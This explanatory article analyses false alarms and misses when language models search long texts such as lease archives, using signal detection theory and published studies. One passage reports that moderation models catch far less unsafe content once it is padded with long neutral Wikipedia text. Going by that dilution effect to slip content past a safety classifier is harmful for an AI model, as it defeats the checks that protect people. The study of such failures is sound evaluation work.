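| Model | Correct reports | Wrong reports | Precision | Accuracy |
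|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate of 2% | 95 | 198 | 32% | 98% |
| False alarm rate of 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% | 95% |
| Never reports a clause | 0 | 0 | none | 99% |

Accuracy falls by only three points, and the useless model in the last row has the highest accuracy of all.

If p is the share of leases that have the clause, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

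When p is small, precision depends far more on the false alarm rate F than on the hit rate H. At a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, cutting the hit rate from 95 to 85 per cent would lower precision only from 32 to 30 per cent.

The same effect appears in real data. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) had Llama 3 8B judge online comments one at a time in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. In the original collection, where 11 per cent of comments were toxic, the model caught 98 per cent of the toxic ones with a precision of 28 per cent. In a sample with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, it again caught 98 per cent, but with a precision of 76 per cent.

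### Sensitivity and threshold

False alarms can become more common because a model has got worse at telling leases with the clause from leases without it, or because it has become readier to answer yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates these causes. It assumes that every lease gives the model some amount of evidence for the clause, and that these amounts form one bell curve for leases with the clause and another for leases without it. Leases with the clause give more evidence on average, but the curves overlap. The model answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds its threshold.

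Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is about 1.64 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. The model with 95 per cent hits and 2 per cent false alarms therefore has a sensitivity of 3.7. A model that guesses has equal hit and false alarm rates, so its sensitivity is zero.

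The position of the threshold is

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A threshold of 0 lies halfway between the curves. The model leans towards answering yes when the threshold is negative and no when it is positive.

Suppose again that the false alarm rate rises from 2 to 5 per cent. If the hit rate stays at 95 per cent, sensitivity falls from 3.7 to 3.3. If the hit rate rises to 98 per cent, sensitivity stays at 3.7 and only the threshold has fallen. Precision in the archive is about the same either way, but the remedies differ. A user can often raise the threshold by rewording the prompt, for instance by asking for a quotation before any yes. Rewording is much less likely to restore sensitivity, which may require a shorter prompt or a better model. On a test that counts only hits, the lower threshold would look like an improvement.

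### Odd but harmless details

Arguably, a single long prompt should cause more false alarms than a rolling summary. A 100,000-token lease file contains many details that resemble the target. It may include a tenant's right to leave early, a landlord's right to enter at short notice, or a break clause that a later amendment deleted. A single prompt includes all of these when the model answers, whereas a summary drops many of them, along with some clauses that do match the target.

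This is reasoning, not an experimental result, and the numbers here are invented to show what it would imply. If a lease without the clause has ten details that could mislead the model, and each does so 0.5 per cent of the time, the false alarm rate is about 5 per cent. A summary that keeps four of those details lowers it to 2 per cent. But a rolling summary over 39 chunks, with a retention rate of 0.97, also keeps only 59 per cent of facts, so the hit rate falls from 95 to 56 per cent. Precision in the archive would rise from 16 to 22 per cent, but the search would miss 44 of the 100 clauses.

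Summarising a long prompt does not always prevent false alarms. If the question is about ending a lease and the model has it while summarising, the model will try to keep every detail related to ending the lease, and those details are the most likely to mislead it later. Rewording can also remove what made a detail harmless, as when "break clause, deleted in 2019" becomes "break clause". A summary can even leave the model unable to tell true matches from false ones, as in the web-address test, where the summaries with more hits also had more false alarms.

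Settling this would require testing one model with both reading methods on a set of lease files, some without the clause, and counting hits and false alarms separately. Each study below tests part of the argument.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

The clearest evidence that a long prompt can make a model answer yes too often comes from a memory experiment. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a list of 980 pairs, each linking an invented object to an invented place. They then asked it 1,960 times whether a particular pair had been in the list. Half of the questions used pairs from the list, and the other half combined a listed object with a listed place it had not been paired with. They ran the test five times with new names.

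Some names appeared in only one pair and others in as many as 20. GPT-4.1 wrongly accepted 16.9 per cent of the new combinations for names that appeared once and 52.5 per cent for names that appeared 20 times. Its hit rate barely changed, from 97.0 to 98.8 per cent. All these questions were mixed in the same prompts, so the increase in false alarms reflects the number of pairs per name and not the length of the prompt.

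Cao and colleagues also compared the probabilities the model gave to yes and no. For new combinations of names that had each appeared once, the average odds were roughly 110 to 1 against yes. When the names had each appeared 20 times, the odds were about even. For real pairs, the odds stayed strongly in favour of yes throughout.

Similarly, "Landlord" and "Term" each appear in dozens of clauses in a lease, so a question about the landlord ending the Term contains familiar words even if no clause addresses this.

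Prompt length also seemed to matter. The prompt kept growing because each question and its answer stayed in it. Between the first 280 questions and the last 280, the false alarm rate rose from 12.7 to 64.9 per cent and the hit rate from 95.5 to 99.0 per cent, while sensitivity fell from 2.83 to 1.92.

The threshold also moved. If that had been the only change, the rise in hits would have come with a false alarm rate of about 31 per cent. Lower sensitivity accounts for the rest of the increase to 65 per cent.

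These figures can't isolate the effect of prompt length, because the later questions also came after more questions. The added text also mentioned the same objects and places, which made it very strong competing text. A 100,000-token prompt of mixed documents would probably do less harm per token.

Related themes had a smaller effect. In another test, GPT-4.1 read a list of 120 words and then judged whether given words had been on it. It wrongly accepted 5.3 per cent of unrelated words and 11.4 per cent of words closely associated with those on the list, such as "sleep" after "bed", "rest" and "dream". Two small open models rejected all of the associated words.

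### Neutral text and missed targets

Tests on harmful content show the opposite tendency. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 moderation models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, counting strict and loose settings separately. They surrounded samples already labelled safe or unsafe with Wikipedia text.

As the texts grew from about 250 words to 32,000, the share of unsafe samples the models caught fell from 76 to 25 per cent on average. The share of safe samples they passed changed by only 1.3 percentage points. Eleven of the 15 models flagged safe texts less often at the greatest length. The other four often gave replies that the scoring program couldn't read, and these counted as false alarms when the text was safe.

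The table compares one of these models, the strict version of Qwen3Guard-Gen, with GPT-4.1 in the memory experiment. All the thresholds, and the sensitivities for Qwen3Guard, are calculated from the published hit and false alarm rates.

| Model and condition | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, first 280 questions | 95.5% | 12.7% | 2.83 | −0.28 |
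| GPT-4.1, last 280 questions | 99.0% | 64.9% | 1.92 | −1.35 |
| Qwen3Guard, 250 words | 87.9% | 15.3% | 2.19 | −0.07 |
| Qwen3Guard, 32,000 words | 33.5% | 4.8% | 1.24 | 1.05 |

Both models lost about 0.9 in sensitivity, but their thresholds moved in opposite directions. GPT-4.1 began answering yes to most new combinations, while Qwen3Guard began passing nearly everything.

The surrounding text probably explains part of this difference. Chen and colleagues first removed every Wikipedia passage that any of several moderation models had flagged. That was sensible for measuring misses, but it also removed harmless oddities that might have caused false alarms. Their flat false alarm rate is therefore weak evidence about ordinary, unfiltered documents. The models' detection rate for unsafe samples was also 1.7 to 4.5 points higher when the Wikipedia text was on a similar subject, which would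 fit with related text making a model more likely to flag a prompt.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser's results also suggest that models miss harmful sentences in longer prompts. They tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens. Each prompt contained numbered sentences from social media and online comments, and the model had to list the numbers of the harmful ones.

When Llama 3 judged sentences one at a time, it labelled 71 per cent of a hate-speech collection as hateful, although only 38 per cent was. When it judged them in a list, the share it flagged was much closer to the true figure, but it caught fewer of the harmful sentences. Adding harmless sentences lowered both its recall and its precision. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list may give the model a rough idea of how many harmful sentences to expect without helping it find them.

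Small models can raise fewer false alarms when they read more text at once. In prompts of up to 1,500 tokens, precision was sometimes better than for single sentences. In a lease search, this improvement would not be worthwhile if the model also missed the one clause that mattered.

### Questions with no answer in the text

In both kinds of experiment, the model had to answer yes or no. People more often ask open questions, such as how much notice the landlord must give, where a false alarm is an invented or misattributed answer.

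In *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) measured how often this happens with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A search program ranked Wikipedia pages by how well they matched a question, and the model read them in windows of a fixed number of pages. The prompt told the model to reply that the answer was not in the context if it couldn't find one. The program moved on to the next window if the model gave that reply and stopped otherwise.

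When none of the pages in a window was relevant, the model still gave an answer 54.3 per cent of the time. Adding up to eight worked examples, half of them showing a correct refusal, did not change this rate significantly. Some of the pages treated as irrelevant may have mentioned the answer, which would make the figure too high, but it is far above an acceptable rate for a lease search.

The method worked anyway because the search program put the best pages first. With 60 pages per window, the model read fewer than 0.5 irrelevant windows on average before reaching the relevant one. On one set of questions, it answered 57.8 per cent correctly after reading an average of 77 pages, compared with 57.2 per cent when it read the top 100 pages in a single prompt. On the other two sets, the scores were also nearly identical, and it read an average of 65 and 70 pages.

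Wang and colleagues then reversed the order, putting the worst matches first. The model read an average of 3.8 irrelevant windows, and its accuracy fell considerably. If the model gave a false answer to every irrelevant window 54 per cent of the time, only about 4 per cent of searches would get through four of them without one.

The pages of a lease are not ordered that way. A program that read the file chunk by chunk and stopped at the first answer would often stop too early. Chunk-and-merge avoids this by collecting the relevant clauses from every chunk before answering.

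#### Telling the model not to make things up

A common remedy is to tell the model to say when the answer is missing. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested such an instruction on four models. They added invented facts to text from Balzac's novels and asked 30 questions about each version, including some whose answers were absent. The plain prompt asked for the most logical answer that the text supported. The stricter prompt also told the model to reply "Not mentioned" if the text held no answer, and ended with "Don't make it up."

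The table gives the share of stated facts each model found and the share of false answers, calculated as 100 per cent minus the paper's faithfulness score. Except in the last row, the figures are averages over prompts that filled 10 to 100 per cent of the window.

| Model | Facts found, plain prompt | Facts found, strict prompt | False answers, plain prompt | False answers, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
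| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% | 98.0% | 13.5% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 13.3% | 8.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 78.8% | 16.8% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4% | 90.3% | 25.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, window full | 89.0% | 72.0% | 27.0% | 10.0% |

When its context window was full, GPT-5 mini gave far fewer false answers under the strict prompt, but it also failed to report many facts that were in the text. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this loss a "Safety Tax". If the facts found count as hits and the false answers as false alarms, the model's sensitivity was about 1.85 with either prompt. The strict prompt raised the model's threshold for answering but did not make it better at telling a present fact from an absent one.

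The strict prompt can still be worth using. In an archive where one lease in 100 has the clause, it would raise precision from about 3 to 7 per cent but lose 17 of every 100 clauses.

Longer prompts lowered the share of facts found more than they raised the rate of false answers. With the plain prompt, the four models gave 0.5 to 5 points more false answers when the window was full than on average, while GPT-5 mini found 7 points fewer facts and Claude found 11 points fewer. Here too, the surrounding text was a novel and contained few rival answers.

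#### Looking for one exact sentence

Models reject absent targets much more reliably when the target is very specific. *TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) gave models transcripts of US Congressional debates and asked for the start and end times of a quotation. When the quotation was not in the transcript, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly reported no match in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, on transcripts of 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. In a smaller test, the GPT-5 models had no false alarms.

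Several things could explain the difference from the 54 per cent in Wang and colleagues' study. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a newer model. Also, a transcript seldom contains two sentences that could pass for the same quotation, whereas pages that a search program picks for their similarity to a question are full of plausible answers. A question about break clauses in leases probably falls somewhere in between, since they use standard wording but often modify it.

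Even a model that correctly reports finding nothing in 95 per cent of searches without a target can have low precision when targets are rare. If only one search in 100 had a real target, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent would mean that at most 17 per cent of the model's reported finds were correct.

### Alarms multiplied across chunks

The simplest calculation favours a single prompt. Suppose the model checks each chunk of a lease separately for a clause, with a false alarm rate of 2 per cent per call, and an alarm on any chunk flags the whole lease. A lease without the clause is cleared only if every call is right, so the chance of a false alarm over n chunks is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The last column assumes that the model detects the clause 95 per cent of the time when it is present and that one lease in 100 contains it.

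| Window (tokens) | Chunks | Leases wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 39 | 55% | 2% |
| 8,192 | 15 | 26% | 4% |
| 32,768 | 4 | 8% | 11% |
| 128,000 | 1 | 2% | 32% |

With the smallest window, the search would flag more than half of the archive.

This assumes the false alarm rate per call is the same for a short chunk as for a whole file. If odd details cause the alarms, a longer chunk should have a higher rate because it contains more of them. The number of chunks makes no difference if each detail has the same chance of misleading the model wherever it appears. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that misreads a standard clause once will probably misread it again.

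Chen and colleagues cut safe texts of 32,000 words into chunks and counted a text as flagged if the model flagged any chunk. On average, six models flagged 35 per cent when the texts were cut into 64 chunks, 45 per cent with 128, 58 per cent with 256 and 75 per cent with 512. The models flagged about 16 per cent when they read the texts whole.

The increase is large but far smaller than it would be if errors in different chunks were independent. The same models flagged 14 per cent of safe texts made up of a single short chunk, and at that rate per chunk they would flag practically every text with 64 chunks. In these texts the labelled sample probably caused most of the alarms, and each chunk of Wikipedia text needed to add only about 0.4 per cent. Again, the result might be worse with text other than cleaned Wikipedia text.

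Chunking also helped catch much more unsafe content. On the longest texts, using chunks of 256 words raised a score that combines hit rate and precision from 40 to 78 out of 100. But 58 per cent of the texts in that test were unsafe. If only one in 100 were unsafe and the false alarm rate were 45 per cent, precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe) would be at most about 2 per cent, even if the model caught every unsafe text.

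### Alarms from missing context

Some false alarms from chunks occur because the chunk lacks the text that would show a suspicious passage to be harmless. The best evidence comes from software security. In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) gave six models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, program files with a known security flaw, along with the repaired version of each file. Each model had to report whether the file contained that type of flaw and copy out the faulty line.

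The models flagged nearly every file. For one type of flaw, the published scores imply that GPT-4 Turbo flagged about 100 of 105 repaired files, while it identified the right line in 63 of the 105 faulty ones. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it asked for any line that might contain a bug, which even a repaired file usually has, and its only example showed a bug.

Sovrano and colleagues then cut the faulty files into chunks of 500 to 6,500 characters. With the best chunk size for each model and flaw, the hit rate rose by 37 per cent on average. GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 47 to 63 per cent on flaws that let an attacker tamper with database queries. False alarms rose too, and most of them came from lost context. For example, all six models flagged a line that put a user's input straight into a database query, because the code that made the input safe was in another chunk.

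The lease file has the same problem. A chunk may state that the landlord can end the Term on six months' notice, while a later amendment deletes that clause. A model that reads only that chunk would be right to raise an alarm, but the alarm would be wrong for the whole file. A larger window helps by putting the clause and the amendment into the same call.

In some tools, missing context causes only a minority of false alarms. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) classified 5,896 false alarms from tools that search whole software projects. It attributed 63.3 per cent of them to misclassified points in the program and 14.6 per cent to context cut off between functions. Longer prompts would probably do little to reduce the misclassifications.

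#### Knowing what is normal

Even a complete text may lack the background a model needs to recognise an ordinary detail as ordinary. One example is searching computer logs, the records software keeps of its own activity, for sequences of entries that indicate a fault. According to *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025), models without background knowledge caught most faults but also flagged many normal events. Larger models were only somewhat better. Looking up comparable log entries and adding them to the prompt raised precision notably in medium and large models.

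*KRONE* (2026) varied the number of normal examples in the prompt from none to seven. Adding examples improved precision without reducing the number of faults detected. Without any examples, the model missed many faults in logs whose wording gave no sign of a problem, so examples can help reduce both false alarms and missed faults.

Here a longer prompt reduces false alarms because the added text shows the model what to ignore. Similarly, a lease search could include the standard version of the lease, so that the model can tell routine wording from a special right for the landlord.

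It seems best to keep the log itself short. *LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested log windows of 5 to 100 entries and found that language models did best with 10 to 20. The paper attributes this to limits on context length, but 100 log entries would normally fit in a current model's context window, so dilution is at least as likely a cause. It also found that the same log sequence could get different verdicts in different runs, so a single run gives only a rough idea of a model's false alarm rate.

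#### A second look

A first pass can flag too much if a second call reviews each alarm. For the lease file, that call would receive the flagged clause and the definitions and amendments that bear on it. If it confirmed 95 per cent of real clauses and wrongly confirmed 10 per cent of false alarms, false alarms would survive in 0.2 per cent of chunks instead of 2 per cent. With 39 chunks, the share of leases wrongly flagged would fall from 55 to about 8 per cent, and precision would rise from 2 to about 11 per cent. With a single prompt, precision would rise from 32 to 82 per cent.

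These figures depend on the checking call's mistakes being independent of the first call's. A clause that caused the first mistake may well cause another, particularly if the same model does the checking with no new information.

McCammon tested a related approach, in which an ordinary text-matching program first narrowed the transcript to a short passage and the model then found the quotation in it. For quotations with slightly altered wording, accuracy rose by 4 to 50 points compared with searching the whole transcript, and the cost of each correct answer fell by at least 87 per cent. The text-matching step works because a quotation shares most of its words with the original. A lease clause about early termination may not use those words, so for leases the first pass would usually need a model too.
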